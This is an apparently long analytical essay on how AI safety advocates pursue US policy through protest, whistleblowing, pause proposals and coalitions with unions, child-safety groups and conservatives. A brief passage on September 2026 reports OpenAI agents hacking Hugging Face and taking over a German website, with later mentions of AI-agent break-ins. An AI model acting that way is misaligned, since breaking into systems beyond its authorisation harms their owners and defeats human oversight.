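A movement can also attract people its organisers don't want. On April 10, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives. That record is reassuring about movements in general, but if the allegations are true, contact with a peaceful group did not prevent this attack.

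Even the language of a campaign can damage an organisation that also wants to advise officials. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman regretted the wording, but Leicht had feared this kind of harm to expert credibility.

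Katja Grace, known for surveying AI experts, thinks fears of rousing the public are overdone. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) objects to treating the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that advocates would be unwise to awaken. Grace also thinks that failing to stop dangerous AI soon would be far worse than stopping too much of it. Grace expects that clumsy regulation would mostly slow AI down by accident, and that people would be unlikely to forget about such a useful technology forever.

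Grace's argument about the stakes holds if the probability of catastrophe is high, but clumsy rules can fail to slow AI down. Congress could respond to public anger with a law on electricity prices, consider AI dealt with and leave the most dangerous models alone. The November 2026 votes suggest that the public is less wild than Leicht's "spirits" but has its own aims. Voters overwhelmingly rejected particular data centres but split almost evenly on measures that only set up a procedure. Advocates could have predicted this result, but could not easily have redirected voters towards supporting audits.

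Some campaigners are trying to take the extinction argument directly to the public. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. One reader, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse the term with Trump's new name for AI. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and knew about superintelligence. MIRI could check this easily by asking viewers afterwards what they thought the film was about.

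### What protest does, and what radicals do to moderates

People tend to protest where opinion is already shifting, so comparing towns that had protests with towns that didn't is misleading. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. The protests were rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009, and rain kept people away from some of them. The dry places had larger rallies, stronger local movements afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each additional protester produced well over one additional vote. Representatives from the dry places also voted more conservatively in Congress.

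Rallies can therefore change what legislators do, at least when a major party is ready to adopt the cause. That condition matters for AI because both parties are divided on it. The Tea Party also drew large crowds across the country on the same day, and protests about extinction from AI have not come close to that scale.

The effects of protest also depend on tactics. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates' vote share was 1.6% to 2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Based on a comparison that again used rainfall, violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%.

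A movement's *radical flank*, the members who use the most extreme tactics, can also affect support for everyone else in it. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), participants supported a movement less when its protesters did things that were harmful or highly disruptive. But *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that a radical group can help a moderate one. Its 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups, and they supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics had this effect, but radical demands did not.

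The results fit together if people dislike disruptive protesters and turn to the moderates as the acceptable version of the same cause. Something similar seems to have happened in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for climate policies did not change, but support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, with larger increases among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. That rise is suggestive at best, because it was only three points and the study had no comparison group.

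Moderates can benefit from comparison with radicals only if the audience can tell the groups apart. That is difficult in AI safety, because its researchers, lobbyists and protesters often share funders and attend the same conferences. A senator who reads about an arson attack may not know which of them to count as moderate. None of these experiments measured whether a legislature passed anything.

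European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are the most hopeful precedent for people who want to stop a technology. Charlie Harrison studied them in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023). American GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef. Greenpeace and other groups blocked ships, tore up trial crops and pressed supermarkets, which began removing GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, despite pressure from large companies and the American government.

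Harrison takes this as evidence that fairly small protests can win quickly against powerful interests. The protests probably helped, but the campaigners had two advantages that AI protesters lack. First, companies needed permission to sell each new crop, so a minority of governments could stop them by withholding it. In the United States, a company does not need a licence to train a frontier model, so protesters would have to get a new law passed. Second, shoppers could choose food without GM ingredients, and supermarkets lost little by supplying it, whereas AI companies sell largely to businesses that want the most capable model.

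Later scientific reviews found no evidence that the approved GM crops were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The episode is therefore better evidence that protest can stop a technology than that protesters choose technologies that should be stopped.

### Did a resignation produce a Senate bill?

Staff at AI companies can pressure both the government and their own employer because they know things that outsiders don't. In the second week of September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up company shares and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

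The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that Coxon's letter, which drew more than 100 million views, put Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind the same bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. If that were right, one person's resignation would have achieved more than years of lobbying.

The dates don't support this claim. On the morning of September 10, about two days after Coxon's post, Gold was already reporting that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the same effort as still the most likely route to a law that year, though old disagreements were returning. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies,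 override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. Senators from two parties are very unlikely to have begun negotiating such a broad bill only after Coxon's post.

Coxon was not the only reason for alarm. On September 4, Irwin (2026) described OpenAI agents hacking the company Hugging Face and taking over a German website in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence, although later coverage listed it among the responses to Coxon. On September 16, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others sent Senate leaders a coalition letter, citing both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act.

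The News International also called Cruz a co-sponsor of the bill, but the senators had not introduced a bill. On September 29 Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce one before the election. Coxon probably sped up talks that were already under way and made more members take a public position, which is a great deal for one employee to achieve.

The effects outside the Senate may have been larger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that grew when company chiefs called for a slowdown. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown after Coxon's post, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It is unknown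 whether either company would have done so anyway. In the House, Coxon's warning strengthened interest in a special committee on AI, which Solender's sources thought had a decent chance of being created if Democrats won the majority.

Other prominent researchers had left AI companies and raised similar alarms since 2023, with less effect on Congress. The News International attributes the difference to the support Coxon had from current employees. Within hours Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two more employees echoed the concern. Their support made it hard for the company to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

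A senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A bigger problem for Alfour's diagnosis is that the House Speaker did not act even after the extinction argument had reached Congress from people with inside knowledge.

### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Against SURA* (2026) against concluding from one effective resignation that many more people should resign. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for a position that had become popular among people worried about extinction. It holds that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop developing more powerful AI even if its rivals carry on, that concerned employees must quit even if they work on safety, and that a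 concerned country must restrict AI even if other countries don't.

Alexander also wants a global pause, and calls the attempt to get one Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and that the outcome would then depend on what he calls Plan C. In Plan C, the companies that care most about safety stay ahead of the others, agree among themselves to pause when AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander argues that SURA would ruin this plan because those companies would already have shut down or lost their most worried staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes much of Alexander's essay but agrees that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C.

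The trade-off can be written as a sum. If *p* is the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance of a good outcome with one and *c* the chance without, then:

chance of a good outcome = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 20%, *a* is 90% and *c* is 60%, which gives 66%. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would raise *p*, the chance of a pause, to 25%, but lower *c* by removing careful people from the companies. The resignations would do more good than harm only if *c* fell by less than two percentage points. For somebody who puts *c* at 20%, the same rise in *p* would make up for a fall of four and a half points. This explains why people who think safety work is hopeless in a race find it much easier to recommend quitting.

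Mowshowitz doubts that *c* would fall. Extreme versions of SURA could harm the fallback, Mowshowitz argues, but a reasonable number of people leaving and saying why might help both plans, because public alarm also pushes companies to be more careful. Mowshowitz is unsure which way the effect goes. The events of September support the claim that a departure can draw attention. They provide less evidence that departures help both plans, because nobody has measured what Anthropic's safety work lost or gained when Coxon left.

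Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, define the pause in terms that suit its own teams, and move staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not follow, it would resume training. The company would lose some of its lead but would still exist if Plan C became necessary.

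Alexander would prefer companies to promise that they will pause if their rivals do. Irving replies that this is harder than it sounds, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. Irving's own plan has the same problem, since the company would need similar evidence to decide whether to resume. But by then the company would already have paused, and outsiders could see that a pause was possible.

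Anthropic has not accepted even this version. Amodei wrote in November that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious about a deal. If China refused a deal, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Like Irving's plan, this is a reversible pause, which Alexander's definition of SURA leaves out.

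In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as the cruder nationalism of people who simply want America to win the AI race. Supporters of both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side and that they must therefore build it first. Alexander had once urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as open debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force, and racing is the second kind. If every group that trusted itself followed Plan C, they would create the race they all say they fear.

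*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander gave in reply: someone can hate war without asking Ukraine to surrender, and can favour nuclear disarmament without wanting one country to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. Pace offers a different comparison, in which a drug cartel is arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartel, it would be unlikely to reward the militia.

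These analogies differ on whether the better side is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian shell does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a superintelligent AI built by a careful company might still kill everyone. Whether Alexander's comparison or Pace's is closer depends on *c*, the probability that a careful company succeeds, which cannot be estimated by analogy.

The size of the careful company's lead also matters. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander that safety measures are expensive and that only a company with a lead can afford them. (Mechanize, an AI firm, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to end up being less than a month. Rivals would then overtake it soon after it paused, as Decker fears. Plan C would also fare badly, because researchers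 would have less than a month to solve a problem they have worked on for many years.

Employees also have options between silence and resignation. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They could sign without leaving their jobs, and with so many signatures no company could easily single out its own staff. The request was correspondingly mild, since it asked for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" would involve. Employees who understand how training works are well placed to draft an answer, and most of them would find that easier while they still work at these companies.

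### When each route has the better chance

An advocate can often choose between persuasion and public pressure by asking why a particular decision-maker has not acted. If a committee chair has never considered incident reporting, a briefing takes little effort and may be enough. If the chair understands it but fears a primary challenge paid for by AI companies, another briefing won't help, but pressure from several thousand constituents might. In September 2026 the Speaker and the president belonged to the second group. By January 2027 the Speaker will be a Democrat, and many new members will be hearing the details for the first time, so briefings should achieve more than they did in the autumn.

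The choice also depends on the measure. Public pressure can help pass a rule that companies will fight, but only if voters can understand the rule and the version they would demand is worth having. Voters can understand "No data centre here", but it does little about dangerous models. "Companies must tell the government when their AI breaks into a hospital" might meet both conditions, and an advocate could poll it before spending money on a campaign.

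An organisation that tries both to persuade insiders and to build public pressure risks undermining both efforts. A group that gives Republican staff confidential advice will probably lose its meetings if it also leads a protest outside a Republican's office. Groups with separate names, staff and funders have a better chance of benefiting from each other's work, and the protesters among them should keep to nonviolent tactics. The groups still need some contact, so that someone has a bill ready when public pressure makes a legislator want one.

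Whether an employee should resign depends a lot on how easily the company could replace them. A researcher who makes models more capable and could be replaced within weeks gives up little influence by leaving. One of the few people who can delay an unsafe release gives up much more, and may do better to stay and publicly confirm what a departing colleague says, as Hubinger did. Employees who leave will be more persuasive if they can describe something officials can check, such as an incident the company did not report, than if they can offer only a probability of extinction.

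## Which allies are worth having, and what do they cost?

Public pressure requires constituents, and persuasion works better when it comes from somebody the legislator already trusts. AI safety groups have few members and few long-standing relationships in Congress, so they often rely on allies for both, and those allies usually want something in return.

*Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007) lists six resources that an alliance can use: members with legal authority, public support, information, volunteers, money and skilled leaders. By late 2026, AI safety groups had plenty of information and, thanks largely to Anthropic, plenty of money, but they were short of volunteers and of credibility with Republicans. A church network in a key senator's state might therefore add more than another rich donor.

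Even a reasonable demand from an ally can make a bill harder to pass. Suppose that 53 Democratic senators and four Republicans support the incident-reporting law. A union can bring in the other three Democrats if the bill also makes companies give notice of layoffs caused by AI, but that clause drives away two of the Republicans. The bill now has 58 supporters instead of 57, but it is further from passing, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Even with all 56 Democrats, the bill needs four Republicans, and it now has only two.

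Allies also affect a group's reputation. A Republican aide who sees a safety group's name beside a left-wing campaign's may stop answering the group's emails. The group also loses some freedom to bargain, since a compromise it would accept alone may look like a betrayal to its partners.

### Shared beliefs and shared enemies

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the *advocacy coalition framework* in the 1980s to explain who works with whom on a policy over a decade or more. They sort beliefs into three levels. *Deep core beliefs* are general values, such as how far to trust markets or government. *Policy core beliefs* apply those values to a whole policy area, and include views on how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare counts. *Secondary beliefs* concern details, such as the budget of one programme.

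An *advocacy coalition* consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work to a significant degree. Sabatier expects them to give up details long before policy core beliefs. He also expects the line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay fairly stable for about a decade. People tend to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they really are, which Sabatier calls the *devil shift*, and the resulting fear helps hold each side together.

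Members of an alliance of convenience agree about one proposal but don't share policy core beliefs. If Sabatier is right, the alliance should last while the proposal is a threat and break up when its members have to design something together. He gives an example close to this, in which recreational and commercial fishers in California joined forces against marine protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem and split into separate camps within the alliance.

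*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) reports that some studies found stable coalition membership and others found defections. Critics think that researchers who use the framework pay too little attention to self-interest. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarises work by Pechmann and Hinkel, who want researchers to consider beliefs about short-term material benefit as well as beliefs about the good of society. A union whose members expect to lose their jobs to AI may therefore be a more dependable ally than a commentator who finds AI sinister.

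AI is also a young policy area, whereas Sabatier's predictions concern mature ones, in which specialists have argued for years. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) describes AI as one of the few important issues on which politicians and voters are still making up their minds. Alliances over AI may therefore shift more easily than alliances over water or taxes.

### The alliance that stopped the moratorium

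In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senators later changed the clause so that only states that gave up regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported it, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

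The opponents had very little in common. Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's Democrats, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among them, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Their reasons differed as much as their politics:

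- The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, supported Trump's bill and "American AI dominance" but wanted to keep their states' powers.
- Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped to pass protections for children that the clause would have undone. Her legislature would not meet again for two years, as Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, reports.
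- Parents whose children had died after online harms wanted to hold companies accountable. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and Nashville's musicians, whose voices AI can copy.
- The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis attacked an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Many conservatives still resented those companies for what they saw as censorship during the Covid pandemic, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

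AI safety advocates opposed the clause because it would have blocked state laws on frontier developers, but they had little influence on the public argument. Mowshowitz observes in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk aloud.

They all agreed that states should not have to give up their laws while Congress offered nothing in return. Distrust of large technology companies came closest to a shared policy core belief, but some held it more strongly than others. Paxton, for example, wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state.

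The alliance nearly broke on the last weekend of June, when Cruz offered Blackburn a shorter moratorium of five years, with exemptions for child safety laws and for a Tennessee law against copying artists' voices. She accepted. Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage, and on Monday night she withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole clause. Cruz said that the deal could have "passed easily" otherwise. It would have given Blackburn most of what she wanted and safety advocates almost nothing, because the exemptions did not cover state laws on frontier models. An opponent can often break up an alliance of convenience by meeting one member's particular demand.

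Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause, but senators agreed far less than that count suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and the only vote against came from Thom Tillis, who opposed Trump's wider bill. Mowshowitz accepts the policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face once the clause had lost. The contest was over a few Republican votes. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) concludes that a small rebellion was enough because the Republican majority was slim and the Democrats were united.

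### Why it was easier to block than to build

The tax bill was a budget measure, which the Senate can amend by simple majority, so four Republicans and 47 Democrats could remove the moratorium. An ordinary AI law needs 60 votes to get past the filibuster.

Allies also find it harder to agree on a new law than to agree to block one. They can oppose a bill together as long as each prefers the existing law to it, but to pass a bill they must all prefer the same text to the existing law. If five groups would each accept half of all possible AI bills, and their preferences were unrelated, only one bill in 32 would satisfy all five. Real allies' preferences overlap more than that, but each new partner can still rule out some of the remaining bills.

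Blackburn wanted Congress to pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it overrode the states, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. But defeating the moratorium did not remove House Republican leaders' existing objections to that bill, which Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted two days after the vote.

The alliance outlasted its first fight. When industry allies tried to put a moratorium into the defence bill that November, UnHerd (2025) reported that Bannon, Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and governors as different as Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis were again united against it. This fits Sabatier's account well enough, because the threat that united them had returned. But their strength was limited to Congress. In December Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, creating a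 task force to sue states over their AI laws.

Some of its members have since agreed on positive demands. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that Bannon, the AFL-CIO union federation and Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden, all backed a March 2026 declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence. Signing a declaration is easier than writing a law because the signatories can leave open how to define superintelligence, who would enforce the ban and what they would trade for it. Congress can also pass bipartisan laws when they are narrow. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz, which targets sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and which large technology companies did not fight.

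The drawback of the 2025 alliance became clearer later. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that most of its members would never accept a law that overrode state rules in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. When two members of Congress proposed such an exchange in June 2026, prominent safety groups rejected it (the next section considers whether they should have).

In *A Coalition For The Future*, published in autumn 2025, Leicht urged safety advocates to make that exchange instead with the people who most wanted to speed AI up, since both groups took the technology seriously. Leicht warned in *The Devil You Know* that if safety advocates helped drive the "tech right", the Silicon Valley faction around Sacks, out of the White House, populists who understood AI poorly would probably replace it. A divided governing party also gave outsiders a chance to play one camp against the other.

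Events have only partly supported this warning. After Sacks left, Treasury and security officials, rather than populists, gained influence over AI policy. But by that summer Leicht was describing the resulting policy as erratic, and safety advocates had no more say over it than before. Each camp also suspected the other of planning to cheat on the bargain, as one would expect from the devil shift. And a federal law that overrode the states would take effect whether or not the companies later supported strong enforcement.

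### Where other groups' aims meet

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six camps. The Tech Right wants few rules and a single national law. The AI Safety camp worries about catastrophe, and the AI Ethics camp worries about discrimination and other present harms. AI Populists care mainly about who controls the technology, while MAGA Populists distrust the industry and are loyal to Trump's movement. Pragmatists focus on the text of bills.

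These labels are only a rough guide. Gage lists Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, but Nicastro calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers when describing the right's AI sceptics. "Safety" can also mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, depending on the speaker, so it is better to ask a possible ally which clauses it would support than which camp it belongs to.

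| Possible ally | Demand it may share | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of data centres | Slower growth in computing power | Local voters and volunteers | Attention moves from models to buildings |
| Unions | Notice and oversight when companies deploy AI | Members, and influence with Democrats | Labour clauses that Republicans reject |
| Child safety groups | Testing before release, legal liability | Sympathy in both parties | A long fight over age checks |
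| National security conservatives | Tests for hacking and biological weapons | Credibility with Republicans | Pressure to race China, and secrecy |
| Safety-minded AI companies | Audits and incident reporting | Money and technical knowledge | Suspicion of self-interest |

Opponents of data centres have the most visible results. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, reports that the research project Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were delayed or blocked in the first three months of 2026. Some AI Populists hope that slowing construction will make the companies negotiate. This may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, since a company that cannot build in one county can build in another, and the first county's campaigners will have got what they wanted. Safety groups could still ask campaigners to support a second demand, such as that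 companies tell the public what a proposed data centre will be used to train.

That alliance would put safety groups at odds with the building trades unions, which want the construction jobs. Teachers' and professors' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that attacks AI industry money. Actors and writers are fighting over consent and payment for training data. Gage finds that the AFL-CIO has not united these groups behind a single position on AI. An advocate therefore has to choose a particular union, and might do best with one whose members would use the proposed protection. Nurses, for instance, might want a safe way to report a hospital's AI failures.

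Child safety groups agree that companies should be accountable but disagree about how. Fairplay and Encode want a legal duty of care and age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital rights groups call age checks an identity checkpoint for the internet. An AI safety group that adopts the whole child safety agenda sets itself against these digital rights groups, some of which might have supported audits of frontier models. A joint campaign for testing before release would avoid most of this dispute.

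National security conservatives share safety advocates' concern about hacking, biological weapons and the theft of AI models. They also tend to regard losing to China as a catastrophe in its own right, so they may support tests only if they don't delay American companies.

Some religious conservatives are closer than any of these groups to people who fear superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made human beings in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a colleague of Bannon's, called trying to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors". They would agree with many safety advocates that companies should not build superintelligence at all, which is a policy core belief in Sabatier's sense. They may be lasting allies in seeking a ban, but they may not help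 much with audits, because audits are partly meant to let companies build such systems more carefully.

### AI companies and the charge of capture

Alliances with AI companies raise a different suspicion, that of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics on both left and right see it in AI safety policy. The AI Now Institute argues that industry persuaded the US government to let company expertise lead AI regulation. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and of harming start-ups as a result.

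*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how groups with different motives can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported the bans because they closed legal sellers, leaving the bootleggers with less competition. The Baptists' sincerity did not prevent the bootleggers from profiting. In AI, a licence that costs $50 million would have little effect on OpenAI or Google but could keep a new competitor out.

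Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to Sacks by pointing to California's SB 53. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies to protect start-ups, many of which are its customers. This is a good answer to the claim that the law was meant to crush small rivals. The 2024 debate over SB 1047 also counts against the capture theory. Much of the industry fought even that fairly narrow bill, as AI Now itself points out, and companies rarely spend money to defeat rules that benefit them.

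SB 53's exemption for small companies spared start-ups, but it does not address AI Now's broader concern or show whether the law is strong enough. A company can gain influence after a law passes by supplying the regulator's experts, writing the technical standards or choosing its own auditor. SB 53 also requires little of a company that already publishes a safety policy, so supporting it was a much smaller concession for Anthropic than supporting compulsory outside audits would have been.

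Safety groups would find it hard to refuse industry money. By November 2026, Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million, twice its total earlier in the year. In September, Gage estimated that AI-related political groups had raised less than 2% of their money from donors outside the industry. Even Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money "politically toxic", had received its largest gift, $200,000, from an OpenAI employee.

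A gift from a company's employee is different from a gift from the company, and neither proves that the donor controls the group, but opponents can use either against it. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Anthropic has been accused of hypocrisy, and Gage finds the same division among safety advocates. A group that takes such money can limit the damage by publishing the terms of the gift and campaigning for at least one rule its donor dislikes. For Anthropic, that might be a rule giving the government the power to stop a training run. If the donor stops giving as a result, the group will know that the money depended on its policy positions.

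### One party, both or a group for each

Sacks attacked safety advocates more often than he attacked populists who were far more hostile to technology. One explanation, from Leicht, is that there were no "AI safety senators", so attacking the movement offended nobody in Sacks's party. Allies in a party can therefore protect a movement from attack as well as vote for its proposals. By late 2026, advocates disagreed about how to get such allies.

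Tomorrow Together wants Democrats to be the party voters trust most on AI. The group spent $6.5 million in the midterms, then announced a $1.1 million research effort on how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Its co-founder Rob Flaherty argues that voters did not know which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign and that Trump then gave Democrats the lead. A party has good reason to act when it has large majorities and expects to win on the issue. Leicht summarises a more forceful version of this argument, in which Democrats will drive technology regulation and cannot build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so safety advocates should join that alliance or spend their money elsewhere.

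This may be right about 2029, if a Democrat wins the presidency. Until then, a federal law will need support from Republican senators and, in practice, Trump's consent. Sabatier expects people to have more reason to include their opponents when the political system requires broad agreement, and few systems require broader agreement than the American one. The data analyst David Shor told a Democratic conference in November that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties favoured regulation. If one party claimed the issue as its own, it could destroy that bipartisan support.

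Public First tries to stay bipartisan. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and it has one super PAC for each party. The Democrats it backed mostly won in November and the Republicans mostly lost, as a later section discusses. Staying bipartisan keeps it possible to win Republican votes, but a group that must not offend either party has to stay quiet about jobs, energy and many other issues that voters connect with AI.

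Leicht prefers separate organisations, each with its own staff, donors and arguments. A Republican who distrusts technology companies might listen to a safety donor, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would refuse to meet a group with ties to an AI company. If each has their own safety group, the two can fight over taxes and jobs while supporting the same clause on frontier models. Opponents would also find it harder to campaign against the whole movement. Public First gets only part of this benefit, because its two super PACs belong to one network and anybody can trace much of the money to Anthropic.

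Separate groups may ask for different things. If one tells a senator that audits are essential and another says they are pointless, the senator can safely ignore both. Experienced political staff also follow their own judgement, so funders would lose control of tactics. These drawbacks seem worth accepting to pass a federal law before 2029, provided the groups agree on a few clauses in advance. In a state that one party firmly controls, such as California, joining that party's existing alliances is easier and probably enough.

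### Does "security" win conservatives?

A new name might help win over Republicans without a change in demands. In 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These cases would support the idea only if conservatives became more supportive and the institutes kept doing the same work.

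The British case is a poor test of the first point, because a Labour government made the change. The second point mostly holds, though AISI dropped its work on bias. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change, and it kept testing models for dangerous abilities. Its results on Mythos later helped alarm an American administration that disliked the word "safety". But AISI had always measured risks instead of demanding rules for developers, so it had few demands to give up.

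In the American case, the demands on the institute did change, because it also had to resist foreign rules. CAISI kept testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Its new name did not include "security". When Lutnick announced the change, he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", so some conservatives distrusted that label too. The institute's survival under Trump has some value, but Leicht was still calling it "embattled" a year later.

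The executive order of June 2026 involved a similar exchange. Officials who cared about hacking accepted pre-release testing that they would probably have rejected if it had been presented as "AI safety", but only if it was voluntary. By October the White House was also worried about controlling models, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer are a more likely cause than any change in vocabulary.

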